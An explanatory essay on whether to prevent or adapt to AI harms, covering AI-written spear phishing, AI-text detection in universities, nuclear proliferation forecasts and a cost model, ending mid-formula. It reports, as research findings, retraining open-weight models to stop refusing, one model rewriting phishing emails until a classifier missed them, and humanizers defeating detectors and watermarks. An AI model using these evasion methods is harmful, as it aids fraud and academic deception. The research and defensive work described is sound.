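# When to accept that an AI harm cannot be prevented

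## The choice between preventing a harm and living with it

Societies can try to prevent a harm that comes from a new technology, or they can let the technology spread and change other things to reduce the damage. This choice arises for AI harms as different as fraudulent email, sexual images made without consent and the loss of human control over AI systems, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them.

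Phishing is a convenient first case because it is common and researchers have measured it. A phishing email is made to look like a message from a trustworthy sender so that the reader will click a link, give up a password or send money. A spear phishing email is personalised. It greets one employee by name, mentions their current work and seems to come from a colleague. Until recently a criminal had to research each target by hand, but an AI system can now do the research and write the email.

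### From a language model to a theft

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as the end of a causal chain with five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing.

Development creates the capability. A company trains a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and the model writes fluent, persuasive prose. Even if no one at the company has fraud in mind, a model that can draft a real note from the finance department can also draft a fake one.

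How much control a developer has over diffusion, the step at which a capability reaches users, depends largely on who holds the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an answer. A developer that keeps them private can monitor what customers ask for, refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model altogether. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so its developer gives up those powers on release. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss as permanent. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, but no one can recall the copies on private machines. Users can also retrain an open model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. Open weights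 also benefit people with honest purposes, who can keep their data on their own computers or adapt a model to a language that the big companies neglect.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) puts the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. On hacking tasks, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for two recent models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag gives defenders some of what the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when people know a capability is coming and when it is widely available.

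For phishing, that time has run out, as an experiment on the third step (use) shows. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Given only an email address, their program searched the web for it, read the first five results, wrote a short profile of the person, picked a plausible sender and composed the message. It used only open-weight models, run on the researchers' own hardware, so no AI company could refuse the request. Producing 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on a single graphics processor and cost roughly $120, or 3 cents each.

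In the university experiment, 10 percent of the people sent a personalised AI email clicked the link, compared with about 4 percent for generic phishing emails, whether a person or a model had written them. The researchers also spent nearly 12 hours writing 100 personalised emails by hand, and 24 percent of those worked. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found no such gap. Their click rate was 54 percent for both fully automated emails and emails by human experts, against 12 percent in a control group, but they had only 101 participants across four groups. The university experiment is the better guide to how often an ordinary workforce clicks, and its staff had received a warning and training materials a week before the emails began.

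In the chain Bernardi and colleagues describe, the initial harm comes after the click, when the criminal gets into the company's systems and reaches the sensitive information. The impact is whatever follows. In their example, the criminal steals documents from an arms manufacturer and sells them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

More often the harm is financial. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center put 2025 losses from business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, at $3 billion. Only a little over $30 million of business losses that year were recorded as AI-related, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). That figure is probably too low, since the victim of a well-written email seldom learns who or what wrote it.

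### Where a measure can act

It is possible to intervene at each step. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the first two steps capability-modifying, because they change which AI systems exist or who can access them. They divide measures at the later steps into avoidance, defence and remedy.

| Kind of measure | What it tries to stop or reduce | Example for phishing | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
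| Development | The capability itself | Training a model to refuse requests for phishing emails | Prevention |
| Diffusion | The capability's spread | Offering a model only through the developer's servers and closing abusive accounts | Prevention |
| Avoidance | Harmful use | Taking staff contact details off the web; prosecuting senders | Prevention of the harm, adaptation to the capability |
| Defence | The initial harm | Filtering email; requiring a colleague's approval for access to sensitive files | Adaptation |
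| Remedy | The later impact | Freezing a stolen payment; compensating victims | Adaptation |

Prevention stops a harm from arising by blocking a capability, its spread or its harmful use. Adaptation takes the capability's existence and spread as given and reduces the damage through changes elsewhere in society. The two overlap at avoidance, which stops a harmful use while the capability remains available. For example, a law might deter a criminal from sending an AI-written scam email without restricting the model. The overlap matters because people often say that an AI harm "can't be prevented" when they have only shown that a capability can't be contained.

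Bernardi and colleagues classify criminal penalties as avoidance, even though courts impose them after the damage is done, because their main effect is to deter the next person who considers the crime. The line between defence and remedy is even less fixed, since it depends on which event one calls the initial harm. A second login check on an employee's phone is a remedy if the initial harm is the theft of a password, but a defence if it is the theft of files.

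Measures that limit the capability come too late to stop models already on private computers from writing emails like those in the university experiment. They may still matter for stronger models, because the hand-written emails did more than twice as well as the automated ones and a better model could close that gap. But open-weight models are just months behind, so these measures would only delay the harm.

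To avoid the harm, Czybik and colleagues recommend that organisations publish less information that anyone can link to an email address. But in their data, about 12 percent of people with a little or a moderate amount of public information clicked, while those with the most were the least likely to click. When given a long profile, the models paraphrased and drifted off the subject, and their emails became vaguer. An employer that shortens long staff pages might therefore gain nothing, at least against models of this kind.

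Defences had mixed results. The university's commercial filter flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. Heiding and colleagues had much more success using a language model, which correctly classified 97.25 percent of 381 emails and raised no false alarms. That is encouraging, but the test used a fixed set of messages, and real attackers revise theirs. Czybik and colleagues describe earlier work in which one model kept rewriting a phishing email until a second model no longer classified it as suspicious.

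So their first recommendation is to assume that some people will click and to limit the damage. An organisation can divide its network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, and give each account only the access its owner needs. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the experiment, says more bluntly that some accounts will eventually be compromised.

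Once stolen money has been transferred, how much can be recovered depends on how quickly someone acts. Help Net Security reports that in 2025 the FBI centre's recovery team acted on attempted thefts of more than $1.1 billion and got $679 million frozen, about 58 percent. The remaining $420 million or more is residual harm, meaning harm that still occurs after the chosen measures are in place. Such remedies also depend on what the thief took, because a copied weapon design cannot be frozen the way a bank transfer can. For stolen designs, the best remedy Bernardi and colleagues suggest is to have planted false documents among the real ones before the theft.

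### Two meanings of resilience

Writers on AI policy often recommend "resilience", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Bernardi and colleagues define it as the capacity to adapt. In their account, a resilient society can spot a risk, work out responses, put them into practice, check the results and start again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more broadly, as the ability to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" shocks. Under this definition, much prevention also counts as resilience, because resisting includes steps that make a shock less likely, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the materials for a pathogen.

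The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension within the idea of resilience between coping, which preserves a system as it was, and adaptation, which may require changing it. A firm that restores its files from backup after a break-in has coped. If it then stops allowing payments to be authorised by email alone, it has adapted, and the next fake invoice is less likely to be paid. A usable definition of resilience covers both, as the capacity to absorb harm, recover from it and keep adapting.

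Protocols for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks. A proposal to stop trying to prevent a harm and adapt to it instead therefore needs its own evidence, because adaptation may work no better even where prevention is failing.

### Acceptance without approval

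Acceptance is a decision to stop trying to eliminate a harm and to manage what remains. Because it concerns the goal, it does not correspond to any particular point on the chain. A company that filters its email for years while believing that the police will one day end phishing has adapted to the harm without accepting it.

The word "accept" easily misleads, because in ordinary speech it means being content with something. British safety regulators distinguished accepting a risk from tolerating it when they wrote about nuclear power. The Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) describes an "acceptable" risk as one that people will take "pretty well as it is", and a tolerable risk as something to "keep under review and reduce still further if and as we can". Accepting an AI harm means tolerating it in this sense, while continuing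 to work on reducing it.

Road deaths are the familiar example. At the time of the revision, traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain, and the Health and Safety Executive observed that this did not keep anyone off the roads. No one approved of the deaths, and the authorities did not neglect them. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay for general readers on the same framework of avoidance, defence and remedy, describes how deaths began to fall from around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags and crumple zones made crashes less deadly, while speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving made bad driving rarer.

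Drink-driving also shows that accepting a harm is different from legalising it. It remains a crime, although no police force expects to catch every offender, and legalising it would remove one of the measures that keep deaths down. Similarly, a company that plans for an employee clicking on a phishing link has no reason to want fraud legalised, since fear of prosecution still deters some senders. Smoking, by contrast, is legal, but governments still work to discourage it. It is also an example of neglect, because people lived with the harm for years while hardly anyone managed it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that decades passed between wide understanding of the damage and serious measures to reduce it.

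Most actual policies combine several of these options. Bernardi and colleagues draw a comparison with climate policy. Mitigation cuts emissions, addressing the problem at its source as capability-modifying measures do for AI, while adaptation includes building flood defences and changing which crops farmers plant. Governments and investors fund both at once, and adaptation receives 27 percent of climate finance, according to an OECD estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite. The comparison is useful only up to a point, because every tonne of emissions a country avoids does some good whatever its neighbours do, whereas restraint over an AI capability can fail all at once if a single developer publishes the weights.

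That difference may lead people to give up on prevention early, and there are signs of a shift in emphasis. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a fourth pillar of their research agenda, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control, because they thought efforts to prevent harm were not enough by themselves. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if developers had used them, so a harm that people have failed to prevent may still be preventable. Living with the damage may not be an option for some harms, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems. The Health and Safety Executive allowed for such cases in its own field. It held that some risks are so great that a society must refuse them outright, and that it makes sense to ask how far to reduce a risk, and at what cost, only below that level. The question for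 each AI harm is therefore when to stop aiming to eliminate it.

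## What "unpreventable" means and what would show it

The most common argument for giving up on eliminating a harm is that nobody can prevent it. People who say this may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence and a different response.

### Four claims behind one word

In its weakest sense, "unpreventable" means that nobody can reduce the harm to zero. This is true of burglary, road deaths and almost every other harm, so it gives little reason to give up on prevention. A filter that stops nine in ten fraudulent emails is worth having even though the tenth gets through.

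A much stronger claim is that nobody can reduce the harm by much. This is a claim about tractability, or how far a given effort reduces a harm, and if it is true, there is good reason to put the effort elsewhere. But it is hard to establish because it covers both methods that have failed and methods nobody has tried.

People sometimes call a harm unpreventable when it could be reduced, but only through a sacrifice no one should have to make. For example, a company could end email phishing by taking email away from its staff. Whether a sacrifice is acceptable depends on prices and values, so the claim can be true one year and false the next, and two people who agree on the facts can still disagree about it.

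Sometimes the speaker means only that they can't prevent the harm alone. An employer, for example, can't arrest a fraudster in another country. Other people may still be able to act, so this is a reason to look for allies or press for a law.

"Can't be prevented" fits all four claims, so an argument can shift from one to another without anyone noticing. Often it starts from the claim that the harm can't be reduced to zero, which is the easiest to show, and ends with advice that makes sense only if nobody can reduce the harm by much. Guidance for Australian universities provides a small example. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), written by Lodge, Bearman and colleagues for the country's higher education regulator, says that detecting AI use in student work "with certainty" is "all but impossible". That rules out perfect detection. But in *From Compass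 to Map* (2025), a Future Campus article introducing the guidance, they called detection "not viable". They may be right, but a method is unviable only if it isn't worth using, and showing that would take error rates and costs.

Other mistaken inferences are just as easy to make. A lecturer who cannot make AI companies put a hidden mark in the text their models generate may conclude that nobody can. A university that rejected a detector because it led to too many false accusations may keep calling detection impossible after the error rate has fallen.

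### Proofs, records and structure

An impossibility proof is the most certain kind of evidence, but it applies only to situations that meet its assumptions. Such proofs also tend to rule out perfect prevention but not large reductions in harm. Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can recognise every computer virus, yet antivirus software remained useful. Anyone relying on a proof has to check whether its assumptions hold in practice and which of the four claims it supports.

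A record of failed attempts is more direct evidence of whether people can reduce a harm by much. The attempts need to have been serious, meaning that someone funded them, enforced them and kept going long enough to correct mistakes. They should also have used different methods, since ten failures of one method may have a single cause. A record can also go out of date, especially where the tools change every few months.

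Structure means the features of a problem that make prevention easy or hard for anyone who attempts it. One is how many actors someone would have to restrain. Another is whether there is a chokepoint, a step that most routes to the harm must pass through and that few parties control, such as the banks that handled payments for spammers. Others are whether outsiders can see the act, whether its cost is falling, and whether a single defector can undo everyone else's restraint. For a new harm, structure may be the only evidence, because nobody has had time to try anything. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can easily overlook a chokepoint until they search for one.

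The case that a harm cannot be prevented is strongest when serious attempts by several methods have failed and some lasting feature of the problem explains why the next attempt would fail too. Without that explanation, repeated failure may only mean that people haven't found the right method. If nobody has made serious attempts, the explanation is still a forecast.

### A proof about AI-written text

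All these kinds of evidence exist for one problem that universities have faced since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, which is that students can hand in AI-written essays. The harm is that students can graduate with degrees certifying skills they don't have, and one way to prevent it is to detect the essays.

A detector is a program that gives each text a score, and a higher score means AI is more likely to have written it. The university picks a threshold and treats any text above it as suspect. A human text above the threshold is a false positive, and an AI text below it is a false negative. Raising the threshold protects honest students but lets more AI text through.

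Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that every such program faces a limit. Their proof uses the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI writing. For any collection of texts, there is some probability that an AI produces a text in that collection and some probability that a human does. TV is the largest difference between those two probabilities across all possible collections. It is 0 if human and AI writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

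The texts that a detector flags are one such collection. So the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by TV at most. To catch 90 percent of AI essays while flagging 1 percent of human ones, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89. Averaging the same limit over all possible false positive rates gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If TV is 0.2, no detector can exceed 0.68.

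The mathematics is sound, but it leads to pessimism only if TV shrinks as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption by training small networks on artificial text and by comparing different sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with human web pages. In both cases, larger models came closer to the original. Their claim that the results indicated "the impossibility of developing reliable detectors in practical scenarios" goes well beyond the theorem.

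Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), replied that longer samples make detection easier. Even when single sentences are hard to tell apart, the distance between the two sources grows with the number of sentences and approaches 1 exponentially fast. Similarly, if one coin lands heads half the time and another 60 percent of the time, a single toss does little to show which is which. After 500 tosses, someone who guesses "biased" whenever there are more than 275 heads will be right about 99 percent of the time. Sentences in an essay depend on one another more than coin tosses do, so the real gain from length is probably smaller.

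For ordinary AI text, the assumption about better models has turned out to be wrong. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial detectors and general AI models that were simply asked to judge who wrote each text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 percent of fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be written by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. One of the paper's twelve authors works for Pangram, but the result for Gemini is just as strong. By the theorem's logic, such results are possible only if TV is about 0.97 or higher for texts like these.

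A likely reason is that GPT-2 learned only to continue web pages, whereas companies also train today's chatbots in how to answer, which gives them a recognisable style. Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98 percent of the texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Errors, early and late

The first AI-text detectors deserved their bad reputation. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested an older open-source detector, trained on GPT-2 output, which flagged between 31 and 78 percent of human passages as AI-written, depending on the genre. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) describes findings that early detectors were systematically biased against people writing in a second language and sometimes gave different results for the same text on different days.

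They were also easy to evade. Sadasivan and colleagues used a smaller model to reword AI text, and the share that one OpenAI detector caught fell from 100 to 60 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. They tried the same attack on watermarking, in which an AI model favours certain words in a hidden pattern that a detector can look for later. Accuracy fell from 97 to 80 percent with one rewording program and to 57 percent with another, although the second also damaged the writing more.

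Two years later the best detectors were far more accurate. Jabarian and Imas took 1,992 passages people had written before 2020, from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write matching ones. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged less than 1 percent of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2 percent of AI passages. GPTZero and Originality.ai, also commercial, wrongly flagged up to about 2.4 percent of human passages. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions of all three available in June 2026 on 495 human passages. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19.

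General AI models have caught up too. Desai and colleagues found that on a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, did so 94 percent of the time.

Detectors do much worse against people who try to evade them. Epoch AI gave AI models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, which a student could also do with a few old essays. The three detectors missed between 10 and 18 percent of the results, and about a quarter or more of the scientific writing.

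Commercial "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors, can do better still. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 642 academic abstracts, then ran the results through a humanizer called Undetectable AI. Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96 percent of them. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram held up well against another humanizer, StealthGPT, but they expected a continuing arms race. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the disguised abstracts still made sense, so a human marker might have rejected some of them.

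The findings on honest use are more troubling. When the AI model had only polished an existing abstract, Pangram flagged 64 percent of the older abstracts and 80 percent of the recent ones. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. A student who works out an argument and asks a chatbot to improve the English may be more likely to be flagged than one who has the chatbot write everything and then disguises it. The polishing in this experiment went beyond correcting grammar, and the texts were published abstracts, not student essays. Still, a university cannot tell from any score how much of the thinking was the student's own.

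So the evidence supports some of the four claims more than others. Universities can't catch every AI-written essay, but they can now catch nearly all of the undisguised ones. The claim that nobody can reduce the harm by much may be true, for now, of students who use a good humanizer. Someone who accepted that claim about all AI text in 2023 would have been wrong by 2025.

### What a false accusation costs

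Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes if a university uses it often enough. Requarth reports a calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who took at face value Pangram's claim that its detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 human-written texts. If students hand in 500 to 1,000 pieces of writing over four years and their teachers check every one, 5 to 10 percent of students will be falsely accused. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, told Times Higher Education (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*) that it tests to keep false positives under 1 percent. At 1 percent, the same students could expect 5 to 10 false flags each.

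The calculation assumes that every flag leads to an accusation. A university that checked only major essays, or asked to see drafts and talked to the student first, would accuse far fewer innocent people. Universities have not always taken that care. Washington State University (2026) reviewed its hearings on AI misconduct from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 percent ended in "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence. The students in those cases were not necessarily innocent, but they went through a hearing on evidence that could not support a penalty. The university has since cancelled its Turnitin detector.

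Jabarian and Imas propose a way to make the trade-off explicit. An institution first chooses a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will tolerate. It then sets the detector's threshold to stay under the cap and accepts whatever AI text gets through. In their tests, only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5 percent and still detect AI text well.

Many universities have decided that no realistic error rate is low enough. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) lists the University of Waterloo, which dropped Turnitin's AI detection in September 2025 over its unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations, and Curtin University, which followed in January 2026. According to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026), Patrick Traynor and colleagues judged commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". These conclusions are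 about how much harm from errors is acceptable. They are compatible with the low error rates in recent tests, because a mistake that hardly matters in a survey of newspaper articles can end a student's degree.

### Where universities have control

Better detectors do little to change the basic problem. Cheating with AI is hard to prevent when students write essays at home and much easier to prevent when they work under supervision.

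| Structural question | Essay written at home | Supervised exam or oral |
|---|---|---|
| Whom must someone restrain? | Every student, or the makers of every capable AI model and humanizer | The students in the room |
| Is there a chokepoint? | None that a university controls | The room, the equipment and the questions |
| Can others see the act? | Only through traces in the text | Usually, though smart glasses make it harder |
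| Is the cost of cheating falling? | It is already close to nothing | Probably, as wearable devices spread |
| Can one defector undo the effort? | One student can't, but one developer of unmarked text can | No |

A university can do little alone about AI cheating on essays written at home. Watermarking, for example, depends on the AI companies. If they all marked their text, universities could easily catch the most blatant cheating, but Requarth notes that the companies have no incentive to do it. One company's watermark also doesn't cover another's models. Google's SynthID does not work on content from ChatGPT, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. And once an open-weight model is public, nobody can force its users to leave a watermark in place.

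The Australian regulator had earlier faced an easier problem in contract cheating, where a student pays a company to write an essay. According to Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia*, the regulator hoped that legislation and the courts would put these companies out of business. Whether or not that worked, those companies existed to sell essays. A chatbot is a general product, and a court could hardly shut it down because some students use it to write essays.

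So regulators have turned to the part of the process that universities do control. Lodge and colleagues set out three approaches for Australian universities. A university can permit AI within limits, although in most cases allowing any use means allowing it for the whole task. It can set work in which AI makes no difference to what the student has to demonstrate, or it can supervise the student directly.

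Each way of organising this has drawbacks. A university can quickly add one supervised task to every subject, but the reliability of a degree then depends on dozens of separate tasks, and teachers may fall back on exams that test complex skills badly. Planning assessment across a whole degree requires fewer supervised tasks but much more coordination between teachers, and there are few successful examples in degrees where students choose their own mix of subjects.

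England's regulator, the Office for Students, moved in the same direction in November 2026. It wants assessments to measure students' knowledge and skills reliably and may sanction universities that fall short, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). There is less agreement on how to do this. Rust's *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (2026) argues that the advice doesn't require universities to replace coursework with traditional exams. A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) considers exams without technology a poor test of students' skills.

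Some business schools have revived the oral defence, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026). A paper described in the same publication's *Universities’ AI safeguards promote ‘enforcement illusion’* suggests replacing unenforceable rules with essays written under supervision and lab work signed off by tutors.

Supervision may not stay reliable either. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) covers a case in New Zealand that one expert called "the tip of the iceberg". The expert doubts that banning the glasses will solve the problem. But an invigilator can at least inspect a student's glasses, which nobody can do when the student works at home.

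Redesigned assessment is avoidance, in the sense used earlier for phishing, because it adapts to AI's ability to write essays while still trying to prevent the harm. Universities that have dropped their AI detectors have given up on policing unsupervised writing, but they have not accepted that degrees will certify skills their graduates lack.

### Kennedy's forecast of nuclear spread

Experts have predicted the spread of nuclear weapons for decades, so their record offers a check on confident predictions that a dangerous capability will spread. The best-known prediction came on 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban treaty. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He also imagined a president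 in the 1970s facing a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the weapons.

By 1975 only China and India had joined the countries that had tested a nuclear device, though Israel had probably built nuclear weapons in secret. The number of countries with nuclear weapons has stayed below 15 since then. The American think tank CNAS (2026) describes the effort to prevent their spread as relatively successful.

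Kennedy gave his figures with the condition "unless we are successful" and was arguing for more effort, but people often cite them as a failed prediction. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial test ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Without these treaties the forecast might have come true, but there is no way to test that.

A long series of forecasts is better evidence than a single one. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed forecasts of nuclear proliferation made since the start of the Cold War and found persistent errors, mostly toward pessimism. American intelligence analysts, for example, concentrated on which states could build a bomb, but many states with that ability never built one. Some pessimistic forecasts also proved wrong partly because they prompted governments to act. Both explanations weaken the argument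 that a capability must spread to everyone who could have it.

Pelopidas (2011) adds that American experts and policymakers shared a view of nuclear history, the "proliferation paradigm", which narrowed the choices they considered. The changes they thought about were mostly ways to pursue existing policies faster or harder. A shared picture of the future can thus lead a whole field to overlook a way to prevent a harm.

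Still, this history doesn't show that people can contain AI capabilities. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is made in large plants that inspectors can watch, and other countries can detect a test from far away. A company that publishes a model's weights lets anyone copy the model, whereas a new nuclear state doesn't give its weapon to everyone else. The nuclear forecasts are also famous partly because they were wrong, and people seldom retell the many correct forecasts that a technology would spread. The failed forecasts are a reason to distrust a bare claim that something is inevitable and to ask what conditions would make it so.

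### Futility and self-fulfilling claims

The economist Albert Hirschman found that claims like these have a long history in politics. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he examined two centuries of arguments against the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state. Some opponents argued that a reform would make the problem worse, which he called perversity, or endanger something valuable that society already had, which he called jeopardy. Others made what he called the futility argument, that the reform would change nothing because deeper forces kept society as it was. The economist Vilfredo Pareto, for instance, held that a small elite would go on ruling even where everyone could vote.

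Hirschman complained that people declare futility at the first signs of failure, before reformers have time to learn from their mistakes and correct them. The early verdict on AI detectors was premature in this way. He also thought the charges of futility and perversity were hard to reconcile, since a measure with no effect can hardly have a terrible one. A detector can have both faults if it misses disguised essays and flags honest ones, but anyone who alleges both needs evidence for each. The 33 percent rate of failed cases at Washington State University is evidence that detection did harm, but not that it failed to catch cheats.

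The futility argument has a counterpart among people who want change. Hirschman observed that progressives often claimed that history was on their side and that resistance was therefore pointless. The claim that a technology is inevitable has the same form.

Believing that a harm is unpreventable can make it so, because people put less effort into preventing it. Suppose ten companies make all the AI models that students use. Each would add a watermark if it expected the other nine to do so, but none wants to go first and lose customers. All ten will add the watermark if they expect each other to cooperate, but none will if they all think watermarking is hopeless. Either belief would prove correct, even though the technology is the same in both cases.

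Believing that a harm is unpreventable can also distort the record of attempts to prevent it. If funders think prevention is hopeless, they don't pay for serious attempts, and a few years later the lack of success looks like proof that they were right. A forecast that something will happen whatever we do gives people a reason to stop trying, whereas the "unless" in Kennedy's forecast gave listeners a reason to act.

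Some pessimistic claims work differently. If an eleventh company releases an open-weight model with no watermark, students can use it no matter how hopeful the other ten are. One test is whether the harm would continue even if everyone concerned tried as hard as people who expected to succeed. If it would, the obstacle is structural and optimism won't remove it.

It also helps to ask who gains from a claim that something is inevitable. If the public believes that watermarks can't work, AI companies face less pressure to add them. A company building superintelligence can say that someone else would build it anyway. But companies can also profit from claims that a harm is preventable. Pangram, for example, sells AI detection. Requarth criticised its chief executive for using the product to publicly accuse named journalists, although Pangram's own technical report discourages treating it as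 the "sole arbiter" in cases of academic misconduct.

Requarth, who teaches at New York University, had also argued that such detectors were good only for studying large numbers of texts, not for judging a single one. Requarth withdrew that claim in April 2026, after going back to the research and calling independent computer scientists. The company was right that its detector was accurate on fully AI-written text, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Jabarian and Imas, who had no financial interest in the answer, had measured that accuracy the year before.

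## Weighing prevention against adaptation: a cost model

A harm can be preventable and still not worth preventing, because the same money would do more good elsewhere. An attempt at prevention that will probably fail can still be worth paying for if the harm is large enough. Economists have a simple model, which grew out of work on crime, for telling these cases apart.

### Why the best amount of crime is rarely zero

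In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) asked "how many offenses should be permitted". He added up the net damage from crime, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. A government could cut crime almost at will by making conviction nearly certain and the punishment larger than the gain. But police, courts and prisons cost money, and beyond some point spending more on them exceeds the damage it prevents. The total is lowest where preventing one more offence would cost as much as the damage that offence would do.

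Suppose a website carries scam adverts that each cheat people out of $100. Software removes most of them for a few cents each. To find the rest, the site has to pay people to read adverts, and the last few cost $500 each to find. On Becker's reasoning, the site should leave those up and spend the money on something else, such as refunds.

Under this argument, the optimal amount of crime could still be zero. Becker put conditions on the cost curves partly to avoid such extreme solutions, so the conclusion that some crime should remain depends on how costs usually behave. If a single offence could kill a million people, stopping the last one would justify almost any expense.

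The best level also depends on which gains and losses are counted. Becker subtracts offenders' gains from their victims' losses. That is reasonable for a driver who speeds to get to a hospital, but many people would give no weight to the pleasure someone takes in making a fake sexual image of a colleague. The method of enforcement matters too. A fine costs society little beyond the work of collecting it, because the treasury gains what the offender loses, whereas a prison sentence leaves both worse off. So it makes sense to put more effort into preventing a harm when the people responsible are within reach of the law and can pay a fine.

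### Lowering the chance or lowering the damage

In 1972 Becker and Isaac Ehrlich distinguished "self-protection", which is spending that makes a loss less likely, from "self-insurance", which is spending that makes it smaller (Peter, 2024, *The economics of self-protection*). In computer security, firewalls and phishing training are self-protection, while backups and plans for recovering from an attack are self-insurance (Chong, 2026, *Strategic Risk Reduction*).

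Self-protection corresponds roughly to prevention, and self-insurance to adaptation, but some adaptation also lowers the chance of a loss. For example, an email filter doesn't stop criminals from using AI to write phishing emails, but it makes theft less likely. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which models criminals using a chatbot, society's defences can reduce the harm from a successful attempt or make success less likely. In the simple model below, prevention means whatever lowers the chance of the harm, and adaptation means whatever lowers its size.

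Let x be the amount spent on prevention and y the amount spent on adaptation. The chance of the harm, p(x), falls as x rises, and the size of the loss, L(y), falls as y rises. The aim is to choose x and y so as to

minimise x + y + p(x)L(y)

The last term is the residual harm, averaged over the cases in which it happens and those in which it doesn't. If both kinds of spending have gradually diminishing returns, the best budgets normally satisfy two conditions:

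−p′(x)L(y) = 1

−p(x)L′(y) = 1

Here p′(x) is the change in the chance of harm from one more dollar of prevention, and L′(y) is the change in the loss from one more dollar of adaptation. Both are negative, which is why the minus signs are needed. The last dollar spent on each should reduce the expected loss by one dollar. If another dollar of prevention would reduce it by two dollars, the prevention budget is too small.

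The conditions also show why the two kinds of spending are substitutes. In the first condition, the benefit of prevention is multiplied by L(y), so it shrinks as adaptation improves. A company that can restore all its files overnight has less to gain from keeping intruders out. Likewise, the benefit of adaptation is multiplied by p(x), so it shrinks as the harm becomes less likely. Each kind of spending raises the other's marginal cost to society at the rate p′(x)L′(y), which is positive because both factors are negative.

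Costs can have the opposite effect. The formula adds x and y as separate costs, but Chong points out that prevention and recovery may share information and setup costs, in which case paying for one makes the other cheaper. For example, a bank can use the same system for tracing suspicious payments to identify fraudsters and to get money back.

### When the best prevention budget is zero

With diminishing returns, the best x is zero if even the first dollar of prevention saves no more than a dollar:

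−p′(0)L(y) ≤ 1

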